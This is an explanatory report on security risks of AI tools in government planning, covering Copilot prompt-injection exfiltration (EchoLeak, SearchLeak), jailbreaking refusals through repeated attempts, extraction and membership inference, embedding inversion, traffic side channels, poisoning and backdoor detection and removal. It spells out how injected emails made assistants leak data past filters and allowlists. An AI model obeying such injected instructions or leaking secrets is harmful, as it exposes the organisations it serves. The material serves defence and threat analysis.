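Confidentiality labels can also fail to keep material away from a model. A fault discovered in January 2026 let Copilot Chat summarise emails marked confidential, although customers had set rules to prevent this. It affected users' own Sent and Drafts folders, and Microsoft said that nobody saw anything they weren't already authorised to see, according to ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*. That may well be true, but an agency that relied on the label to keep a draft plan away from the model would have lost that protection. The European Parliament instead banned AI tools on staff devices because many of the tools send data to outside servers, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*.

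Checking permissions only for whole documents doesn't stop a model from combining them. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that a model can infer a secret from fragments that look harmless, like the fuel order, ship charter and crane inspection that together gave away the port. The review describes newer defences that check permissions again for each named person, place or unit just before the text goes to the model. *Permit* (2026) presents a method that adjusts the model's internal calculations to match the user's permissions, arguing that document filters give little assurance about how a model uses what it receives.

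### EchoLeak

In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security found a way to make Microsoft 365 Copilot send an organisation's data to an outsider. They called the flaw EchoLeak. The attacker only had to email an employee, and needed no account or help from the victim.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attack in which an email caused Copilot to leak details from internal documents. The email looked like ordinary business correspondence but contained a prompt injection, text that the model would treat as an instruction. The injection took effect only when an employee asked Copilot a question and the software fetched the email along with internal documents. The model then followed the instruction and put sensitive details from those documents into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser loaded the image automatically, which sent the full address, including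 the sensitive details, to the attacker's server without a click. The employee saw, at most, what looked like a broken image.

Microsoft had a filter to catch injected instructions, another to remove outside links from answers, and a list of sites the browser could load images from. The researchers got past both filters with careful wording and formatting. They got around the list by sending the request through a Microsoft service that was on it.

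Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw on its own servers in May 2025, disclosed it on 11 June, and reported no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the U.S. government's National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection used to extract data from a production AI system, but this is true only of attacks that need no click. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw, found in February 2024 and fixed that July, in which an email made the assistant collect data from the inbox and hide it in a link for the user to click.

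### Other exits

Microsoft has closed each of these routes, but researchers keep finding new ones. In June 2026, *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) reported a flaw that an attacker could exploit if the victim clicked one link. Copilot worked with all of the victim's permissions, so the attacker in effect inherited them, according to IT-Administrator's *Copilot verriet alles per Linkklick*. The attacker could reach data such as one-time login codes, which could have given access to other systems.

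On 3 December 2026 the team that had found EchoLeak, now at Cato Networks, published three more flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could be exploited without the user clicking anything. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the researchers used AI agents to write and test the malicious emails, which Microsoft's injection filter again failed to stop. The data left through an image request, links in documents that Copilot had generated, and a supposedly isolated area where Copilot runs code. Microsoft had patched all three flaws by mid-November, and Cato knew of no affected customers.

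In 2025 researchers showed that ChatGPT's Deep Research agent had the same weakness as Copilot. A crafted email could make the agent find sensitive data in a Gmail inbox and send it to an attacker's website. The agent sent the data from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's organisation might have found no trace of the theft in its own records.

An attack that makes the model leak secrets needs three things in the same session: text from an outsider, secret data and a way to send that data out. A planning tool must have the secret data and usually needs outside reports as well, so the way out is the easiest to remove. An agency can block every outward connection from the tool and from the program that displays its answers, then permit exceptions one at a time. The exceptions need care, since in both EchoLeak and SearchLeak the data left through a Microsoft service on the permitted list. On a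 classified network with no internet connection, the tool can't reach the attacker's server, but an insider could still plant a document that makes it copy secrets into a shared folder the insider can open.

Reddy and Gujral also recommend keeping outside text separate from internal documents. One version marks outside text as having no authority, which works only if the model treats it that way. A stricter version never uses outside emails and internal documents in the same answer. That would have stopped EchoLeak, but a planner comparing ports would lose much of the benefit of having both in one tool.

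### Recovering memorised text

Training can adjust a model's weights so that, given the start of a passage, the model assigns a very high probability to each word that comes next. Researchers call this "memorisation", even though the weights contain no files, and they use "extraction" to mean recovering the passage. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the usual test, in which researchers give the model 50 tokens of a training text and check whether it continues with the next 50.

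In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover entire books from four commercial models by supplying the opening of each book and repeatedly asking the model to continue. They recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Harry Potter was an extreme case, and most of their experiments recovered 10% of a book or less.

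A secret order should be harder to extract than a famous novel. Repetition makes memorisation more likely, and the web contains many copies and quotations of Harry Potter, whereas an order may appear only once in an agency's collection. However, developers often fine-tune a model by running through a small collection several times, which has a similar effect. Military orders also follow standard formats, so an attacker can guess how one begins. The attacker's bigger difficulty is checking the result. Ahmed and colleagues could compare the output with the printed book, but a spy who gets the name of a port cannot easily tell whether the model memorised it or made it up.

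### Why a model cannot be trusted to keep a secret

Developers train commercial models to refuse some requests, including those for long passages of copyrighted text. In the Harry Potter experiment, Gemini and Grok complied immediately. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused at first, but the researchers got past the refusals after 258 attempts with Claude and 5,179 with GPT-4.1.

Refusals can fail in this way because a model calculates the probability of each next word from all the text in front of it. If a planner's instructions contain both the name of the port and an order not to reveal it, the order makes the name less likely to appear but doesn't reduce its probability to zero. Suppose the model keeps the secret in 99% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 wordings has a

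1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

chance of getting it. A refusal can be informative too. A model that answers questions about two ports and declines to discuss the third has probably revealed which one the headquarters chose.

Using a language model as the gatekeeper has the same weakness. *ARBITER* (2025) used one to decide which requests each role in an organisation could make, and the model was right 85% of the time on invented test data. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) tested models that turn questions into database queries and have to respect the asker's permissions. The models that leaked less also tended to refuse legitimate requests, and fine-tuning did not remove the trade-off. Ordinary access-control software makes mistakes when someone sets a permission wrongly, but rephrasing a request doesn't change its decision.

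If the port's name is in neither the training data nor the text given to the model, no prompt can extract it. The model can only guess, and with three possible ports it would be right about a third of the time.

An agency should have a separate model for each classification level. Fine-tuning spreads what a model learns from secret orders across its weights, where software can't check permissions for individual facts, so everyone who can question that model needs clearance for all the orders. The unclassified model should learn only from unclassified text, while the secret one can learn from both. Separate models cost more, and they don't keep the details of one operation from an officer who has the same clearance but works on another. Facts that only one of two such officers may know belong in the document store, where the software can check permissions for every question and an administrator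 can delete a document in minutes.

### Testing whether a record was in the training data

Membership inference reveals less than extraction, because the attacker must already have the record and learns only whether the model trained on it. A spy with a leaked report that may be fake might still use the test to find out whether the headquarters holds the same report. If a health ministry trained a model on the records of patients with a certain disease, showing that someone's record was among them would reveal that person's diagnosis.

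An attacker can test whether a model trained on a particular record by measuring the model's loss on it, because a model usually has a lower loss on text it trained on. In one of the strongest versions of this test, called LiRA, the attacker trains many reference models, some with the record and some without. Suppose the loss on the record averages 2.1 in the first group and 2.4 in the second. If the target model's loss is 2.12, it probably trained on the record.

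Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, applied LiRA to models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. In practical settings, its AUROC was below 0.7, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The attack also took a lot of computing power, because the team had to train the reference models on over 20 billion tokens. The result is fairly reassuring about pretraining on large collections, but less so for an agency that fine-tunes a model on a few thousand records, since each record then has more influence and reference models take less computing power to train.

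### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about a single record, whichever test they use. Take two datasets, *D* and *D*′, that are identical except that one contains an extra record. A training method *M* is *ε*-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ eᵋ × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*].

The record's presence can therefore make any result at most eᵋ times as likely, where e is about 2.718. A smaller *ε* (epsilon) gives stronger protection. Suppose an adversary thinks there is a 50% chance that the record was in the data. The table shows how confident the trained model could make them.

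| *ε* | Largest change in likelihood | Adversary's confidence, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 times | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.72 times | 73.1% |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 99.97% |

A supplier that advertises "differential privacy" without giving *ε* has told a buyer very little, because a large *ε* guarantees almost nothing. Real attacks may still be much less successful than the guarantee allows.

Developers usually achieve the guarantee by limiting how far any one record can move the weights at each training step and adding random noise to the combined change. For neural networks, they normally accept a slightly weaker version that allows a tiny probability of exceeding the limit set by *ε*. More noise gives a smaller *ε* and a less accurate model.

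The guarantee covers one record at a time, but a secret may appear in many. If 40 orders mention the same port, the guarantee for all of them together weakens from *ε* to 40 × *ε*. With *ε* at 0.1, this is 4, and the adversary's confidence could rise from 50% to about 98%.

Differential privacy works well for a forecast of hospital admissions, which should depend on thousands of patients and very little on any one of them. It works much less well for a question about a harbour's depth, because the right answer may depend entirely on one survey. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* lists several methods that apply differential privacy to retrieval, and notes that such controls commonly make a system slower or less useful.

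Retrieval is also a reason to limit the number of questions people can ask. A model trained with differential privacy keeps the same guarantee however many questions it answers, but a retrieval tool uses its documents again for each answer, so the values of *ε* add up. If each answer has an *ε* of 0.1, the guarantee after 100 answers could be as weak as an *ε* of 10.

### Rebuilding text from stored vectors

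Storing only the vectors of sensitive documents does not reliably protect the text, although some organisations assume it does. In 2023 Morris and colleagues showed that a vector, which is a list of numbers, can often be turned back into text. They trained one model to guess a text from its vector, and a second to correct the guess repeatedly by comparing the guess's vector with the original. Their best version recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly.

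Elaasar and Lopes applied the method to newer encoders in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026). They tested it on 800 health-related requests and 800 general ones, each 60 to 80 characters long, about the length of a short sentence. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, the method recovered 47.4% of the health-related requests and 24.5% of the general ones exactly, ignoring capital letters. The figures for an encoder from the French company Mistral were 31.6% and 18.5%. Training the attack on the OpenAI encoder took about 62 hours on five graphics processors, which is well within the means of an intelligence service.

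The health-related texts were questions to a chatbot, not medical records. Many may have begun with the same stock phrases, which would make them easier to reconstruct. Military messages are also formulaic, so they might be similarly vulnerable. But passages in a document store are usually much longer than 80 characters. Elaasar and Lopes also did not measure how often the method recovered names and numbers, and a reconstruction that got only the port's name wrong would be of little use to a spy.

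*Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) compares these methods and reports that an attacker needs either access to the encoder or a set of leaked texts with their vectors. Zero2Text, a 2026 method, needs no leaked pairs or special training, only the ability to send text to the encoder. Anyone can pay to use a commercial encoder, so an agency would be safer running its own and preventing outsiders from querying it.

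Adding noise to the stored vectors also makes reconstruction harder, though too much noise would make the search less accurate. Multiplying every vector by a secret number has also been proposed, but it does not work. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) points out that an attacker can undo it by rescaling each vector to a standard length. Multiplying (0.9, 0.4) by 3 gives (2.7, 1.2), but dividing either vector by its own length gives about (0.91, 0.41). The simplest defence is to give vectors the same classification and access rules as the documents they came from.

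### Topics from encrypted traffic

Encryption hides the content of a message but not its size or timing. Chatbots usually send an answer a few tokens at a time, as the model generates it, so an eavesdropper sees a series of small packets. Longer words make slightly larger packets. Answers on the same subject tend to produce similar patterns of packet size and timing, which a program can learn to recognise.

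*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tested whether an eavesdropper could detect the topic of conversations with 28 commercial models just by watching the traffic, as an internet provider or a government could. The two Microsoft researchers used a language model to write 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and mixed the answers' traffic with traffic from 11,716 unrelated questions. They estimated how well their classifier would work if only about one conversation in 10,000 concerned the target topic. For 17 models, they estimated that it could find 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms. An adversary could train a similar classifier on questions about ports and watch a ministry's traffic to a commercial chatbot.

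The estimate is less certain than it sounds. Judging by the precision figures McDonald and Bar Or report, each test included only about 2,300 unrelated questions. A classifier that made no mistakes on that many questions could still raise a false alarm on about one in 800. At that rate, it would raise roughly 60 false alarms for every target conversation it found. McDonald and Bar Or advise a conservative reading, and they tested only one topic. However, an adversary who watches the same office for weeks can combine many weak signals.

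OpenAI and Microsoft now add random padding to each packet. In a test on one model, this reduced the classifier's score, a combined measure of precision and recall, from 97.5% to 92.9%. McDonald and Bar Or think the attack probably no longer poses a practical risk at that level, though they are assessing a fix that their own employer uses. Sending tokens in groups of five or more removed most of the risk for most of the models tested. Sending packets of equal size at a constant rate gives stronger protection but adds traffic and delay. A headquarters could also send each answer whole instead of displaying it gradually. An eavesdropper would then learn little more than the answer's length and the time it took.

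### Learning how a tool ranks options

*Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, distinguishes model extraction from attacks that recover training data. In model extraction, the attacker uses a model's answers to work out its parameters or build a copy that behaves the same way. For a planning tool, the most valuable parameters may be the weights it gives to different criteria, because they show what the headquarters is willing to sacrifice.

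Suppose a tool scores each course of action as

*w* × (chance of success) − (1 − *w*) × (share of the force lost).

A spy with an ordinary account can see which option the tool prefers, but not *w* or the scores. He invents two options. The first has a chance of success 10 percentage points higher than the second, but its losses are *x* points higher. The tool prefers the first as long as *x* is below 10*w*/(1 − *w*). If this tipping point is between 0 and 64, the spy can try *x* = 32, then 16 or 48 depending on the answer, and keep halving the range. Six questions locate the tipping point to within one point. If it is about 20, then *w* is about two-thirds, and the headquarters accepts two extra points of losses for each extra point of success.

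The spy has learned this without opening any plans. An adversary could use the knowledge to predict which of the three ports the tool will recommend, or to calculate how much to exaggerate the danger at one port to make the tool choose another.

Query limits are a poor defence against this attack, because no workable limit would block six questions. They are more useful against someone trying to copy a whole model. If a useful copy needs 10,000 answers and each account may ask 100 questions a day, one account would need 100 days. An agency could protect the ranking better by letting only a few people submit invented options, and by having commanders set new weights for each operation.

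A language model that ranks options in prose has no single *w* to find, and its answers to the same question vary, so a spy would have to ask many more questions. But if the agency uses a commercial model, the spy can put most of those questions to the public version, where the agency's query limits do not apply.

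## Can monitoring reveal that a tool has been tampered with?

Monitoring can often show that a tool's behaviour has changed, but it is much worse at showing whether an attacker caused the change. Agencies still need monitoring because screening and access control both let some attacks through.

Staff can monitor the incoming data, the tool's answers, its users' queries and the model's internal activity. Software can compare this month's data with earlier records, for example by average, spread and each supplier's share. Staff can also track how often the tool recommends each of the three ports and how often officers reject its advice. A long series of queries about invented options may come from a spy working out how the tool ranks plans. The model's internal activity consists of activations, the numbers it calculates between reading a question and answering it. An agency can record these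 only if it runs the model on its own computers, because an online service usually returns just the answer.

### Slow poisoning looks like drift

Suppose an attacker lowers the first port's recorded capacity by 1% every month. A program that raises an alarm when a figure moves by 5% in a month would not detect the change. After 19 months the recorded capacity has fallen from 600 tonnes a day to about 496, so the second port, at 500, appears faster. A harbour that was slowly silting up would produce the same records.

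Such a gradual change would count as drift under the rule of thumb from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners. They recommend regular retraining on the latest data to correct drift, but here that would train the model on the attacker's figures. For high-stakes uses, they also advise analysing the input data directly, which would be more useful in this case.

If the program compared each figure with a fixed starting value instead of last month's, it would raise the 5% alarm in the sixth month. But genuine silting would set off the same alarm. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) also points out that an attacker can add poisoned data while a genuine change is under way. In the weeks after a storm damages the port, for instance, nobody knows what the normal figure should be.

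### Comparisons that tell them apart

A reference scenario is a planning question that staff store with every document and parameter needed to answer it, and with an answer that experts have agreed on. The stored material stays the same, so drift in real-world conditions can't affect the result. If the tool starts to answer differently, somebody has changed the model, the software or its settings, perhaps only in a routine update. Language models vary their answers at random, so staff should run each scenario many times. For example, if a scenario asks which port to use, and the tool used to pick one port in 19 of 20 runs but now picks it in 11, the tool has almost certainly changed.

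Staff can run the same scenarios with the stored parameters and with the live ones. If the results differ, the parameters have changed. Some scenarios should be close to a tipping point, or small changes to the parameters won't show in the results.

A second model built from independent data helps to check the live data. If the harbour is silting up, a model that estimates capacity from satellite images of ships at the quay should also show a decline. If the decline appears only in the model that uses the port's own records, those records are suspect.

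Staff can also ask an earlier version of the tool the same question. If only the current version gives a strange answer, the cause is probably something the developers added between the two versions. An agency that saves a version every month needs at most five comparisons to find which of 24 updates introduced a sudden change, because each comparison rules out about half of the remaining updates.

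| Comparison | The world has changed | Someone has falsified the live data | Someone has altered the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference scenarios with stored data | Same answers as before | Same answers as before | Answers may change |
| Second model built from independent data | Both models show the change | Only the tool shows it | The two models may disagree |
| Earlier version, given today's data | Usually agrees with the current version | Usually agrees with the current version | The two versions may disagree |

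Disagreement between two models does not prove sabotage, because one of them may just be less accurate. A model with a backdoor will also pass all three comparisons if its trigger has not appeared.

### Scanning a model for its trigger

IARPA, the U.S. intelligence community's research agency, began the TrojAI programme in 2020 to find backdoors in finished models. Its teams settled on two methods, trigger reconstruction and weight analysis (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*).

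Trigger reconstruction works backwards from a suspicious output to the input that causes it. With an image model, software can start with a random patch and repeatedly adjust its pixels to make one wrong label more likely. If adding a tiny patch makes the model label every picture "truck", the model probably has a backdoor. Text is harder to search because software can't adjust a word by a small amount. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000 one-token triggers but 125 trillion three-token triggers.

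Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model, often by comparing them with the weights of models known to be clean or backdoored. It is fast and worked best on small models, but in large models the traces of a backdoor become too faint to detect. Trigger reconstruction takes far more computing power, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the programme's most successful method, especially as models grew.

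The best detectors from four teams perfectly separated backdoored language models from clean ones on one test set, where every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. On 12 models with less reliable triggers, the same detectors' results varied widely, and the worst were about as good as guessing. In an earlier round, with models that answer questions about a passage of text, weaker triggers made little difference to most detectors. Weak triggers matter because an adversary who wants to skew a tool's advice over many runs may not need a backdoor that works every time.

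False alarms were a problem throughout the TrojAI programme. Models pick up accidental shortcuts from their training data, such as linking cows with grass, and a detector can mistake these for backdoors. The programme also did not cover models with more than 7 billion parameters, and the leading commercial models are far larger than that.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples. The scanner gives the model only the special markers that open a conversation, collects the output, and cuts it into candidate phrases. It then ranks the phrases by their effect on the model. A trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its answers much less varied.

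A backdoor scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models (88%) whose backdoors produced a fixed output, and it flagged none of 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. With only 13 clean models, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 20%. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner was also tested on six models with backdoors that made them write insecure code, which can take many forms, as bad planning advice would. It found a working trigger for most but not all of them. The scanner needs the model's weights, so an agency can't use it on a commercial model that it reaches only through the supplier's service.

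Some backdoors respond to a subject instead of a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor. This is discouraging for governments, because a trigger such as news of a real invasion or outbreak could also be worded in countless ways.

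Researchers disagree about whether a defender can find a backdoor without knowing what it does. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, argue that this is impossible, because every model contains countless harmless patterns that work like backdoors, such as switching to Spanish when a user asks for it. Microsoft's results count against the strong form of this claim, at least for fixed outputs. But Hughes and colleagues also tested models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and even when they assumed that the defender knew the attacker's aim, their best method recovered the planted trigger only 42% of the time, and two others never did. They also tried thousands of words and phrases one by one. This often exposed the planted trigger, but many other words had the same effect, so an investigator would have had many false leads.

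Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, analysed the weights of two small language models (under 500 million parameters) without running them and recovered part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. However, attackers who know how a check works can often evade it. Khilar recovered none of the 16 triggers in models altered to resist the method, and *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) shows that common drift detectors can miss some changes.

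### Watching for the trigger while the tool runs

If a scan finds nothing, an agency can still try to catch the backdoor when it activates. A simple detector called a linear probe does this with the model's activations. Analysts average the activations from inputs that set off the backdoor (**m**₁) and from inputs that don't (**m**₀). For each new input, with activations **h**, the probe calculates

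(**m**₁ − **m**₀) · **h**

and raises an alarm if the result is above a chosen threshold.

TrojAI's testers tried probes on backdoors in 40 language models. The median AUROC was 0.993, which is close to perfect. The probes averaged 0.998 when the backdoor's output came straight after the trigger, but 0.865 when it could come anywhere later in the text. A biased recommendation at the end of a long planning document would probably be more like the second case, which is harder to detect.

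*LLM Forensics* (2026) also reports almost perfect separation of inputs with and without the trigger in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. But the parts of the activations that revealed the trigger did not always control the behaviour, so an alarm may not show how to repair the model.

These experiments used examples containing the trigger, which an agency would not have. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites a more practical result, in which probes achieved an AUROC above 0.99 even with general example sentences without the trigger. Researchers had backdoored the models in that test themselves, and a real attacker's backdoor might leave different signs.

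### Nine real alarms among 109

A monitor that judges every run has the same problem with false alarms as a detector that screens images. In an invented example, a planning tool makes 10,000 runs a month, and tampering has corrupted 10 of them. The detector catches 90% of the corrupted runs and wrongly flags 1% of the sound ones. It therefore raises about

(0.90 × 10) + (0.01 × 9,990) ≈ 109

alarms, of which nine are real. The tenth corrupted run gets through.

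If each alarm takes two hours to investigate, staff will spend about 218 hours a month on them, more than one full-time job. Eleven of every twelve investigations will find nothing, so after a few months staff may start to dismiss alarms without checking them properly. A crisis would probably make this worse, because unusual inputs would set off more false alarms when staff had the least time.

Commanders also have to decide in advance what to do with flagged plans. Holding every flagged plan for a check would delay about 100 sound plans a month. Commanders could instead hold only the plans that would be hard to reverse, such as an order to send ships to a port, and have staff check the rest afterwards.

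A second, independent check on the flagged runs would remove most of the false alarms. *TokenScanner* (2026) reports that a scanner of add-on files for image generators caught 96.55% of the backdoored files and wrongly flagged 10.95% of the clean ones. The last row of the table applies these rates to 10,000 files, 10 of them backdoored.

| Detector | Real alarms | False alarms | Share that are real |
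|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| The same, followed by an independent check with the same rates | 8 | 1 | 89% |
| *TokenScanner*'s rates | 10 | 1,094 | 1% |

The second check misses one more corrupted run on average. It also helps much less if both detectors look for the same signs, because they will make the same mistakes. In TrojAI, combinations of detectors from different teams did better than combinations from a single team, which is some evidence that variety helps.

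### Recovering from a real attack

Suppose one of the nine real alarms leads investigators to the false figure of 480 tonnes. They should first cut the tool off from its users and other systems, without wiping anything, because the model file, documents and logs are evidence. Liezenga and colleagues chose to detect poisoned images without automatically erasing them, partly because defenders can learn from them what kinds of attack an opponent is trying.

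The investigators then have to find the plans that relied on the false figure. This is quick only if the tool stored the model version with each plan, along with hashes of the documents and parameters used. For example, the tool might have produced 60 plans since the figure changed, 14 of which used the port's capacity. If staff rerun those 14 on an isolated copy of the tool with the correct figure and the recommendation changes in three, they can concentrate on those three and on any later order or budget that copied a result from them.

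Restoring a parameter or a document is easy because the correct version takes effect on the next run. Restoring a model requires a copy from before the poisoning, and the older the copy, the more genuine updates staff lose. Intruders who were inside for months, as may have happened on Cloud One, could have altered the backups too, so an agency should keep several old versions where the tool's administrators can't change them. Staff should run the reference scenarios on the restored version before anyone relies on it. An earlier version won't help if the model already contained the backdoor when the agency downloaded it.

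While the tool is disconnected, staff have to plan by hand. For the three ports this means a few phone calls and some arithmetic, but a combat simulation takes much longer to set up without a tool like GenWar Sim. An agency that has never practised working without its tool will be tempted to reconnect it too early.

### Does only a full retrain remove poison?

Research on machine unlearning gives some support to DFRLab's claim that full retraining is the only cure. Unlearning means adjusting a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain examples. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight unlearning methods on a small image model and a language model with 355 million parameters. Each method received a full list of the poisoned examples and up to a tenth of the computing power used in the original training.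 No method removed the effects of every attack.

Even so, one of the simplest methods, further training on only the clean pictures, worked fairly well against an attack that only made the model less accurate. With 1,250 poisoned pictures among 50,000, it raised accuracy from 69.6% to 86.7%, compared with 89.2% for retraining from scratch. It usually failed against targeted errors. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that poison moves a model's weights in directions that clean examples hardly affect, so training on clean examples does little to move them back. Their tests on much simpler models supported this explanation.

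But retraining also fails if the developers have not found all the poisoned data. In experiments in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, researchers manipulated 1% of the training data, then retrained without the manipulated examples they had identified. The harmful effects remained even when they had identified 80% of those examples. In a collection of 100,000 records, this would leave 200 manipulated records in the training data.

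A repair method called Selective Synaptic Dampening, which weakens the weights most closely connected with the known poison, removed a simple backdoor when the researchers had identified only 10% of the manipulated examples. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) improved the method, cutting the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. Repair can therefore succeed where a full retrain fails, though *MUBox* (2025) found that success depends heavily on the type of attack and its setting.

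Reese and colleagues still consider removing a backdoor completely to be an unsolved problem. The repairs that TrojAI's teams tried reduced the threat, but nobody could be certain afterwards that a model was clean. Microsoft found that fragments of a planted trigger can activate a backdoor, and *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different words can too. Staff who test a repaired model only with the original trigger could therefore wrongly conclude that the backdoor has gone.

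The choice also depends on the model. An agency with a small forecasting model and verified records can retrain cheaply, so it has little reason to attempt a repair. An agency that uses a commercial language model through an online service normally can't retrain it or edit its weights. It has to either wait for the supplier to fix the model or switch to another supplier's model.

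## What would a successful attack do to a government's decisions?

A false result does damage only when someone acts on it. The American military nearly acted on one in spring 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported in the CNN article *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that the military had planned to intercept a Chinese ship because an intelligence report claimed it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. A chatbot had misidentified the cargo. This was an error, not an attack, but a planted falsehood could reach a commander in the same way.

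### From a cargo list to armed boarders

The report came from an analyst at Special Operations Command, the headquarters for American special forces. The analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, its official list of cargo. The chatbot drew on public information and secret intercepts and reached the wrong answer. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. Military decision-makers are used to treating such documents as reliable, according to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*.

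Two of CNN's four sources on the planned operation said that armed personnel were preparing to board, and the other two said that aircraft were already in the air, according to Novosti's *Umalo da izbije rat SAD i Kine*. Just before the operation, officials checked the report more closely, found the chatbot's mistake and called off the boarding, as AFP recounts in The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

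All the sources are anonymous, and CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. Ynet reports that the system combined the public and secret material, but The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that the analyst supplied both. If the analyst gave secret intercepts to a commercial chatbot, the incident was a leak as well as an error. A Defense Department official quoted in The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* would not discuss the case but said the department was committed to verifying all intelligence rigorously.

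### The checks that failed and the one that worked

At least two checks failed. The analyst did not catch the wrong identification, and the military began to prepare an operation based on the report. TechRadar's *It almost started a war* points out that nobody has said publicly what verification took place in between. The report's standard format probably made the error harder to notice, because it gave readers no obvious sign that the central claim came from a chatbot. Labelling that claim as chatbot output might have prompted someone to check it earlier.

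The check that worked came very late, when officials examined the information behind the report instead of relying on its conclusion. It is not clear why they did so at that point, but the prospect of boarding a Chinese ship would have been good reason to check carefully.

The same check would be less reliable against an attacker. In the ship case, the underlying intelligence evidently did not support the chatbot's conclusion. If an adversary had planted a false manifest, officials who checked it would have found that it supported the report. They would have needed separate evidence, such as photographs of the loading or records from the port of departure. An attacker can also choose a less startling claim, such as a port capacity of 480 tonnes a day instead of 600, which probably wouldn't get the attention from senior people that a report of nuclear components does.

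In the same war, an American strike on an Iranian school killed 123 children, according to a letter from two members of Congress described in FedScoop's *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. In Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, three senators cite public reports that an AI targeting platform used outdated map data in that strike, in the town of Minab. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people instead. According to the article, the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, whereas planners would have selected the Revolutionary Guard complex at Minab in advance.

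Both explanations could be partly right, since people are responsible for keeping a tool's data up to date. Nobody has alleged sabotage in these accounts, but if nobody checked an outdated map entry, a falsified one would also have gone unnoticed.

### How far do people rely on AI advice?

In an experiment published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries relied on AI in a security setting. Participants identified aircraft and could change their answers after receiving advice from an AI system or a human analyst. Those with the least experience of AI tended slightly to distrust it. People with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, a tendency that levelled off among those who knew the most.

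The participants were members of the public with no lives at stake, so the result may not carry over to a military staff. If it does, a short introductory course on AI could make officers more likely to accept a poisoned recommendation, so the course would have to include practice with wrong advice. Hershkovitz recommends exercises in which analysts and decision-makers face plausible but unreliable AI outputs.

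Accounts from inside the American government also suggest over-reliance. Intelligence officials told CNN that AI puts analysts under pressure to produce reports faster, which makes mistakes more likely, according to The Indian Express. Several sources worried that younger analysts, who are more used to the tools, may trust them without checking them enough, Novosti reports. These are impressions, and nobody has published figures on how often analysts check. One source said that AI errors like the one about the ship had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community.

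Different parts of the government use different tools, with no common standard for verifying what the tools produce. Heavy use makes this a bigger problem. TechRadar reported that more than 1.3 million people had used the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform within five months and had entered tens of millions of prompts. If there were 20 million prompts and only one in 100,000 led to a serious error in a report, 200 reports would contain serious errors.

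Adding reviewers helps only if they work independently. If three people review each report and each would catch 80% of false claims by going back to the evidence, 0.2³, or 0.8%, of false claims get past all three. If two of the reviewers trust the third instead of checking, 20% get through. A skilled attacker can also write claims that are harder to catch. If each reviewer catches only 40% of those, 0.6³, or about 22%, get through even when all three check independently.

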